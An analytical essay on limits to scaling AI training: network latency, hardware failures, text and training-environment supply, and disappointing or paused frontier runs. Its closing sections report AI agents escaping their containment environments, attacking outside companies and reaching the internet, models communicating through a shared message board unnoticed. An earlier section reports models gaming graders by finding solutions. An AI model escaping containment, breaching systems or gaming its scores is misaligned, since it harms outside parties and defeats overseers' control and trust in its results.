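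In a 2024 study, Epoch AI considered a model with 16 trillion parameters spread over several data centres. Sending its updates through a single fast network switch would take about five seconds per batch, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. More and better switches would raise this limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The distance between data centres matters less. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop. Even if every batch needs two such trips, 300 days allow 240 million batches, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

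Chips also have to compute a model's layers in order, which limits how fast they can process each batch. Each layer needs at least eight matrix multiplications in sequence per batch. These take about 14 microseconds each, including communication within a server, or about 110 microseconds per layer. Larger models have more layers and train on more batches. At about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, with 60 million tokens (pieces of words) in a batch, a nine-month run has a tenth of a second per batch. The minimum delays take up all of that time, so more chips can't help. Messages between servers take longer and lower the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI put this "latency wall" between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

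Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns from each step. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) calculated that moving data starts to limit scaling at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and that the latency wall is at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, though much larger batches might overcome both limits. Epoch AI had called a run ten times the size of the first figure feasible by 2030, so that run may depend on engineers first solving part of the data movement problem.

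Meta has tested a partial solution. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster spread over several buildings, where messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. (GPUs are the chips most developers use for training.) Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building, so only the exchange between copies has to cross the slow links. In a short test, 98,000 H100s in four buildings trained 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters. Each chip performed about 450 trillion operations a second, roughly 45% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Communication was not yet a serious obstacle at that scale.

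### How faults multiply

In the usual way of training, every chip has to be working, and one failure stops the whole run. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) points out that a day on 4,096 chips adds up to more than 11 years of use for a single chip. If chips fail independently,

time between interruptions = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

Meta's Llama 3 run had one unexpected interruption for every 5.8 years of chip use, or about 50,700 hours, counting faults in the servers, network and software as well. At that rate, interruptions come at these intervals:

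| Chips | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 days |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |
| 2 million | 1.5 minutes |

Network links alone could cause failures at a similar rate. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have its first failure in less than half an hour. Dividing five years by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.

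The rule is only approximate. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, which means failures were six times as frequent as the table suggests. The failure rate for one chip depends on the hardware, the software and how quickly engineers remove bad machines.

To avoid starting again after a failure, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. If a save holds up training for c minutes, engineers save every t minutes, failures come every M minutes and a restart takes R minutes, the share of time lost is about

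c/t + t/(2M) + R/M

The first term is time spent saving, the second is time spent repeating lost work (on average half the interval between checkpoints after each failure), and the third is time spent restarting. The sum of the first two terms is smallest when t = √(2cM). Suppose each save takes half a minute (an invented figure). With a failure every 3.1 hours, the best interval is about 14 minutes, and saving and repeating work take about 7% of the time. With a failure every 30 minutes, the best interval is about five and a half minutes, and they take 18%.

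Engineers have since greatly reduced how much saving slows training. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance can save at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, so a failure destroys almost no work. Restarting then accounts for most of the lost time, and it takes longer on larger clusters. In Meta's tests, re-establishing the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on a cluster of 16,000 but about 200 seconds on one of 98,000.

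### OPT-175B and Llama 3

Meta trained OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3, on 992 chips at the end of 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic restarts. Meta removed over 100 machines.

The learning itself also went wrong at times. When the model's prediction error suddenly rose, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with smaller adjustments to the parameters. They also tried a different optimisation method, but it soon stopped making progress, so they changed back.

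*OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the 114-page logbook that Meta published, estimates that the chips did useful work only 52 to 59% of the time. At the speed Meta reported, the run's 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP should have taken about 34 days, but the run took 56 to 63 days, depending on which dates one uses.

Llama 3's training went much more smoothly, although it used 16 times as many chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, with an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on average. (Other papers give 2.7 or 2.8 hours, which matches the rate with planned interruptions included.) Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Meta attributes 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to GPUs, but the counts in its table add to 64%,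 because the percentage printed for the largest category is too low.

Even so, useful training took up more than 90% of the time, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work. The team saw few sudden jumps in prediction error and never had to correct one. The main improvement since OPT was automation. In *HLAT* (2024), a report on training with Amazon's chips, an experimental run without automatic recovery was up 77.8% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the main run, which had it.

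Some faults don't stop the run. A slow GPU can hold back thousands of others, and a faulty one can return wrong numbers without any error message. Meta blamed six of the Llama interruptions on such silent corruption, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that it happened every week or two while training Gemini. Restarting doesn't help until someone finds the faulty machine. Large runs also strain the power grid, according to Meta, because demand can change by tens of megawatts in an instant when tens of thousands of chips pause together.

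### Larger and more recent runs

ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work up to 97% of the time. According to Wan and colleagues, its engineers isolate a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the exact fault while thousands of GPUs wait. Across all of ByteDance's training jobs, staff deliberately restarted runs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, which accounted for 17% of all incidents. The engineers now save up many of these changes and apply them when a failure has already stopped the run.

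Meta reached 95 to 97% on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server holds eight GPUs, the cluster was interrupted every 2.6 hours on average. The per-chip figures in the table below are calculated from the companies' own numbers, which don't all count the same kinds of interruption.

| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip use per interruption | Useful time |
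|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021 | 992 | About 13 hours | 1.5 years | 52–59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years | Over 90% |
| Meta, reported in 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years | 95–97% |
| Meta, estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 years | 44% or 80%, calculated |

The last row has attracted the most engineering work and has the least evidence. Salpekar and colleagues assume a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for training. In their new method, only the copy of the model with the failed chip stops while the others continue. They calculate that this raises useful time to 80%.

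Both percentages depend on the assumption of 18 minutes between failures. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 50 minutes, and the old method would reach 80% and the new one about 93%. A new cluster spread over several buildings may well have more faults per chip, but the assumed failure rate greatly affects the result. The new method's 80% at 18 minutes also assumes a total delay of three minutes per failure. In their single full-scale test, the delays totalled nearly five minutes, which would lower the figure to about 72%. They found two avoidable causes of the delay but had not yet repeated the test.

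Hardware may not keep getting more reliable either. Memory was the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, at 23%. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s, perhaps because they have more memory. Some of these faults are easy to recover from, though. Across 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same hardware fixed 23% of failures.

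Smaller developers have similar problems. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs, or about one incident per nine GPU-years. The team kept four spare servers for the 60 in use. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs whose storage couldn't keep up when the job saved checkpoints, a problem that appeared only at full operating scale. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates a training time of 215 days for its largest model on a new public cluster. Interrupted jobs there later had to queue behind those of other users, a delay that a company with its own chips doesn't have.

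### Weeks, years or a ceiling

Ordinary faults add days or weeks to a run. A job that needs 100 days of useful training takes 105 days if 95% of the running time is useful, and 125 days if 80% is. At 44% it takes 227 days, and the developer would do better to fix the recovery system first. The team's competence matters, but its effect is limited. A team working at OPT's efficiency needs about 1.7 times as many chip-days as one at 95%. Growth in effective compute makes up for that in about seven months at Cotra's rates, and in less than three months at recent rates.

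Limits on the supply of power and chips could delay TAI for longer, because they slow growth for every developer. The slowdown calculated above, from fivefold to 2.6-fold growth in compute, delays an increase of four orders of magnitude by about a year. The delay would be longer if running fewer experiments also slowed algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

Whether engineering limits would prevent a large enough training run depends on how much compute TAI needs. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a run could reach the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor in about 2030 with 3 × 10²⁹ physical FLOP, which is close to what Epoch AI thought feasible. The medium-horizon median would take about 7 × 10³⁰, in late 2032, which is within the range for the latency wall. Engineers can raise that limit by redesigning networks, enlarging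 batches and using fewer layers, but a company that reached it couldn't get past it by buying more of the same equipment.

Epoch AI's calculation also covers only learning from existing data. Learning by trial and error adds further delay. If each attempt at a task takes a day, and the developer adjusts the model only after each round of attempts finishes, there is time for only about 270 rounds in nine months, however many copies of the model work in parallel.

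The records probably make large runs look easier than they are, because most come from teams that had a finished model or a successful recovery system to describe. "Useful time" is also a narrow measure of success, because it counts every step the chips completed, even if the resulting model was disappointing.

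## Data and training environments as limits

A model can be disappointing if it has too little to learn from, even if the cluster training it runs for months without a fault. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons, and the supply of that text grows slowly. Where text doesn't teach a skill well, somebody has to build training environments for it. A forecast that only estimates when training becomes affordable assumes that the data and environments will be ready by the time the chips are.

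### How much public text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the text on the public web with the amount that developers train on. Their 2022 version had high-quality English text running out by 2024, according to Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. A revision in 2024 gave a later date. It starts from the size of Google's index:

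250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text per page / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their simulation, which treats each of these numbers as a range, gives a median of 510 trillion. They think developers can use 10 to 40% of this text without harming the model, and that training on it several times makes it worth three to five times as much. With middle values, that leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. (In their own summary, Villalobos and colleagues give about 300 trillion, and the 400 trillion is for the year in which the stock runs out.)

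The largest training sets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion would reach the whole stock of 400 trillion in a little under four years. The paper's median date for this is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4.

The date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than is compute-efficient, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train the models they deploy at the most compute-efficient ratio of text to model size, so the earlier date may be the better estimate.

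The revision drew on two findings from 2023. Carefully filtered web text can produce better models than hand-picked collections, and repeating text during training harms performance less than researchers had feared. The 2022 forecast's limit applied to one category of text, and it became less important once researchers learned to use another.

Even the later date is a problem for compute-based forecasts. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, an efficient training run of C FLOP needs √(20C/6) tokens. The run of 3 × 10²⁹ physical FLOP that could reach Cotra's short-horizon anchor in about 2030 would need a quadrillion tokens, 2.5 times the effective stock.

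Paying people to write more text would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those wages would be several hundred times the cost of training Grok 4. Private posts and messages would be cheaper and might add two quadrillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Much of this text is also low quality, several rival companies hold it, and training on it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it.

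### Training on the same text again

A standard scaling law shows why compute can't fully replace text. A model's loss, its prediction error on text it hasn't seen, is roughly

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A developer with unlimited chips can make the middle term as small as it likes by enlarging the model, but the last term shrinks only with more text.

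Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what repeated text is worth. A model that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Their fitted formula for U different tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, is

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

Four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are worth one pass over about 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much fresh text, and some models got worse when they saw the same text too often. This is evidence for a hard limit, though only for a fixed stock of text and ordinary training methods. The 2028 forecast already includes the benefit of repetition, so adding it again would count it twice.

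Other methods raise the limit. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even for tasks in ordinary language. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) discouraged their models from memorising, trained several on the same text and combined their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute this would match their baseline using 5.17 times less text. A single model trained to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit of combining models at an eighth of the group's size.

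Efficient training needs text in proportion to the square root of compute. If that saving held for the largest models, stretching the text 5.17-fold would therefore support a run 27 times larger, or about two more years of fivefold annual growth in compute. But the experiments used 200 million tokens, 75,000 times fewer than the largest training sets of 2024. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that the saving persists with more text, but nobody has shown this near full scale.

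*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data is the "true limiting factor" because web text grows linearly while compute grows exponentially. It calls compute "effectively unbounded", but power and memory limit it. The difference in growth rates doesn't show when the data shortage will start to matter. Its better point is that some kinds of data, such as medical text, mathematics and high-quality code, are already scarce.

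### Text that models write

Models can produce enormous amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on model-written text can produce less varied and less realistic output. Including some human text in the training data reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games.

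*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches a similar view two years later. Purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes human data. According to the essay, limits on text are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs, and they made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been. The overall pace held up because developers found other methods, mainly reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a score).

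This is the writer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Developers seem to have turned to another source of training data because they were running short of text. Whether that source is large enough depends partly on how much it costs to train models on long tasks.

### One minute against one week

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the effective horizon length, so slower feedback means a larger run. She estimates the number of samples as 1,700 × P^0.8 for a model with P parameters. For her central model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, this gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. The model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, so with feedback every minute, training takes

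10¹⁶ × 60 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10³² FLOP

With feedback every week and the same number of samples, it takes

10¹⁶ × 604,800 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10³⁶ FLOP

The second run needs 10,080 times as much compute. Effective compute would take about ten years to grow by that factor at Cotra's growth rates, or 3.4 years at recent ones.

Cotra also gives a smaller-scale example, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million in 2020. A developer could now test this with a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's compute.

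Her argument for long horizons starts from how inefficiently models learn. AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play to master StarCraft, which professionals learn in a few years. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading. She thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably produced that ability through selection over whole generations of animals, so comparing two versions of a model might also take months or years of experience.

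She also lists reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. A person can reward a step that usually leads to a good result without waiting for the result, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-horizon skills may also need few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. Its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

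The compute needed for training depends heavily on the mix of short and long tasks in the data. If 1% of the samples need a week of experience and the rest need a minute, the average is about 1.7 hours, and training takes about 100 times as much compute as with one-minute feedback alone. In another of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and the compute about 150,000-fold. She had no measurement of this share, so the formula by itself is not evidence of a limit.

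### The cost of simulating the world

Cotra's formula leaves out the computation needed to run the environment. This is negligible for text, but she thought video games took roughly as much computation as the systems that played them. If the environment needs as much computation as the model, the total doubles, and training becomes affordable about nine months later at the rates she assumed.

The gap could be larger for the evolution anchor, whose 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds and includes nothing for simulating the animals' surroundings. One defender of the estimate calculated that an extra 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s would provide about 10¹² FLOP/s for every 10 m × 10 m square of the Earth's surface, roughly the speed of a good graphics card. That might be enough for a detailed physical simulation, and it would add less than half to the total.

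The compute requirement grows if every animal needs its own detailed surroundings. The estimate assumes about 10²¹ creatures alive at once, most of them comparable to tiny worms, so the same compute budget leaves only a few thousand FLOP/s for each. Giving each one 10¹¹ FLOP/s would raise the total to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP and, at Cotra's rates, delay the point at which training becomes affordable by nearly 18 years. Critics added that simulations may not become more efficient as quickly as learning algorithms do.

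Defenders replied that engineers would not need to copy evolution so closely. They could design smaller worlds with clearer tests, because natural populations were probably far larger than necessary and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Nobody in the exchange could say how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence. The dispute therefore does not support a hard limit or any particular rise in cost, and it mostly concerns an anchor that Cotra gave little weight.

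### What laboratories pay for environments

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use the training environments that laboratories buy. These environments are small, and a typical one is a copy of a travel website, a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. Each task has instructions, such as to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a grader that checks the answer.

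Copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds and reuses them for later models. A detailed copy of a product like the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, but a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000.

The compute for learning from a task can cost more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, and that the compute could otherwise earn $15 per million tokens:

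64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

At a projected 500,000 tokens for 2026, the compute for a task comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a developer reuses the task in five runs. Mechanize concludes that laboratories should pay thousands of dollars for a good task, because a bad one wastes that compute. The company sells training environments and so gains if laboratories agree, but its arithmetic is sensible. At the 100,000 tokens it observed in 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per run.

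According to press reports from September 2025, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. So far, people have been right about the price when they said that a company able to afford the compute could also afford the data.

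### Why good tasks are hard to stockpile

People in the industry told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck is producing more tasks without losing quality. Finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them, checking their work and making sure they don't let a language model do it are harder. Models also find ways to score well without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the solution. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

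A task must also match the model's current ability. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the scores are all the same and the model has nothing to learn from. When each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one success, but at 0.1% per attempt that falls to 6%. Buyers told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

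A company can build copies of office software early, but it can't finish choosing tasks for a model until it knows the model's abilities. Some of this work has to happen during training or between successive models, so it can delay the result even when there is plenty of money.

Specialist start-ups, established data firms and the laboratories' own staff build environments. Mercor, one of the largest data firms, was founded in 2023 and recruits professionals such as lawyers and doctors to write and grade tasks. According to a report on its finances summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and 91% of it came from developers of large AI models. About two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. Expert labour doesn't become cheaper the way chips do, which suggests that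 this cost will keep rising as tasks get harder.

Investors expect this demand to continue. Mercor bought an environment builder in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*) and raised money in November at a $20 billion valuation (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*).

Rival laboratories can often buy from the same suppliers. Exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as tasks that the builder may resell, which gives buyers a reason to share. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identified at least nine American companies that supply Chinese laboratories. Their sales total about $500 million a year, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers data services in general and that nobody has published a separate one for environments. A shared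 market makes it less likely that one laboratory will lack a type of task that the others have.

### Skills that are hard to score

Developers could use far fewer environments if skills learned in one carried over to others. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed Chetan Rane, a product manager at the data company Scale AI, who said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier. He said there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". One environment builder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't improve other abilities as much.

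Forethought also calls generalisation from reinforcement learning fairly limited, and argues that if it stays that way, automating AI research may require data for most parts of the job, perhaps including recordings of researchers' screens. Code is plentiful, but there is much less data that teaches good judgement about which experiment to run. These are opinions rather than controlled comparisons, and companies that sell environments benefit when skills don't carry over. Still, buyers, sellers and an outside analyst broadly agree.

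Developers can sometimes score work whose quality is a matter of taste. ChinaTalk describes vendors hiring consultants and designers to write marking schemes for slide presentations. Even in programming, automatic tests miss some differences in quality, since programs that pass the same tests can vary greatly in how well they are designed. Marking schemes and human graders allow models to be trained on more tasks at a higher price, but a model can only learn from what the graders recognise as good.

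### Whether long tasks cost what the formula implies

Llama 3.1 405B allows a rough test of Cotra's formula. The model has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters. With her usual ratio of 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each second of horizon. Meta used almost exactly that much, so the formula fits ordinary training on text, where the model gets feedback after every token.

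It fits long tasks much less well. Cotra's figure for GPT-3's reading speed implies about three tokens per subjective second, so the 100,000-token attempts of 2025 represent almost nine hours of experience. If feedback came only at the end of each attempt, training a model of Llama's size would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,500 times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest training run known at the time. Yet laboratories were already training models on such tasks.

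They managed this with far fewer samples. For a model of Llama's size, the formula requires over 3 trillion samples. At $480 per task, a developer that spent $500 million on this kind of training could afford about a million tasks and 67 million attempts, which is around 50,000 times fewer than the formula requires. The models had already learned most of what they needed from text, with immediate feedback, so a modest number of long attempts was enough to make them useful. Cotra had listed this as one way horizons might turn out shorter.

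Each attempt does cost more as it gets longer, so that part of the formula still holds. At three tokens a second, a week of continuous experience is about 1.9 million tokens, and 64 attempts of that length would cost roughly $1,800. A million such tasks would cost $1.8 billion, which is expensive but far less than a 10,000-fold increase over the largest runs. Longer tasks may also call for larger models. In the comparisons by Whitfill and colleagues, doubling a model's time horizon took between four and five times as much training compute.

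The evidence so far suggests that data and training environments are a rising cost rather than a hard limit, at least for tasks that a computer can simulate and score. This doesn't refute Cotra's formula for a transformative model, because she meant a system that learns new skills as efficiently as a person. Today's models may not need to learn that efficiently because they were trained on so much text.

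A Forethought writer thinks AI will eventually design a better learning algorithm that doesn't need so much data. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up other jobs from a few months of ordinary, messy experience. Above human level, AI would have no expert examples to copy, and people would not have written millions of explanations of newly invented methods, as they have for existing ones. The writer expects both problems to slow progress but not stop it.

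The argument depends on AI first becoming good enough at AI research to find the algorithm, and the writer considers data bottlenecks plausible at that earlier stage. Good research judgement is hard to score, and it can take months to find out whether a project was worth starting.

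## Training runs that disappointed, were delayed or were stopped

A developer can spend months on a training run before finding out that the model isn't worth releasing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro all fell short of their developers' plans, though none of the three companies was short of money. These cases are therefore evidence about developers' competence to train models. Most of the evidence about their willingness to do so comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic held back training that they could have paid for and probably could have carried out.

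### GPT-4.5

OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before releasing it, when it knew a much larger cluster was coming. Three of the model's developers described the project to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025. They had wanted a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, a term they used loosely, and believed they had built one. They did smaller test runs first, but still started the full run with known problems unsolved and fixed them along the way. Faults that had been too rare to notice on a small cluster became a serious problem on a large one. One bug in a basic routine for adding numbers caused several kinds of crash that had looked unrelated.

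In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's Orion project, which the company then hoped would become GPT-5, was behind schedule. Microsoft had expected the model around the middle of that year, but OpenAI had made at least two large training runs and neither gave the results researchers wanted. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025.

By then OpenAI had smaller models, trained to reason step by step, that beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming. GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run. Less than seven weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API for developers. Its next flagship, GPT-5, followed in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Rivals kept releasing models throughout this period. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days before GPT-4.5, and Google released Gemini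 2.5 Pro a month after it.

A forecast based on what developers can afford would have been roughly right about GPT-4.5, since OpenAI could pay for a run of that size and got a working model. Its staff also learned enough that they thought five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, whose paper credits 284 people. OpenAI chose the wrong thing to train, although it already had the better method in-house. In a TAI forecast, I would count this as a delay of some months for OpenAI and almost none for the field.

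### Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro

Meta had a harder time. In April 2025 it released two smaller Llama 4 models and announced a third, Behemoth, that was still in training. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which it used 288 billion for each token. Meta gave the size of the Llama 4 training data as more than 30 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter and token, that gives

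6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about a tenth of the compute used for Grok 4. Meta also reported that it trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each doing 390 trillion operations a second, which would take about seven weeks. This was an ordinary run for a company of Meta's size, and the hardware seems to have worked.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release from April to June, and then to the autumn or later, because its engineers were struggling to make the model enough of an improvement. SemiAnalysis later blamed several design decisions, including a way of splitting long texts into chunks that made it harder for the model to reason across the boundaries, and a change partway through the run to the method that decides which parts of the model handle which tokens. Meta used Behemoth to help train one of the smaller models but never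 released Behemoth itself.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Seven weeks on 32,000 chips costs about $80 million at the rental price assumed earlier for GPT-4.5. Meta's investment in Scale was well over a hundred times that, though it wasn't only a response to Behemoth's problems. Meta could have afforded to repeat the run many times, but it evidently decided that the same people using the same methods wouldn't do much better. Replacing them took a year.

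Google's case is the least informative of the three. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, but by early September it had updated its smaller Flash models to version 3.8, and at the end of that month it announced Gemini 4 Argon. A company may shelve a model because the training went badly or because a better one is nearly ready, and an outsider can't tell which from the decision alone.

The known causes differ between companies. GPT-4.5 was overtaken by a cheaper method, and Behemoth had design faults that rivals had avoided. This is what one would expect if failures are mostly independent, which is the more favourable case for affordability forecasts. But two cases are very few, and both models were at most slightly ahead of what others had already built. If every laboratory lacked the same ingredient for TAI, runs like these might not reveal the problem.

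### Failures that nobody reports

The public heard about Behemoth because Meta had announced it. A company that drops an unannounced model can keep quiet, and its staff have promised not to talk. As an invented example, suppose outsiders hear of every successful run but only one failure in four. If they count eight successes and two failures, they would put the failure rate at 20%, when there were actually eight failures and the true rate is 50%. Failures can also be overcounted, because journalists write about the failures of famous companies and pay little attention to runs that go as planned. We can't estimate a failure rate from the cases here, but they can show how a run fails and how long a company takes to recover.

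Sometimes even the developer doesn't know that a training run has a problem. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its models had broken into another company's systems. Those months of training would have looked healthy if measured by useful chip time.

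### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its agents escaped the environments meant to contain them, attacking outside companies in July and reaching the internet in September. After the July incident, it first stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one at a time to decide which could resume, as it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

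On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a test, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. OpenAI's own rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. The government does not seem to have forced the decision. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

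*OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August. The hold on its largest planned run therefore lasted less than two months, even if it began at the start of July. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did have critical hacking ability. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, it began releasing the model with restrictions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run to date, which used more than 100,000 GPUs.

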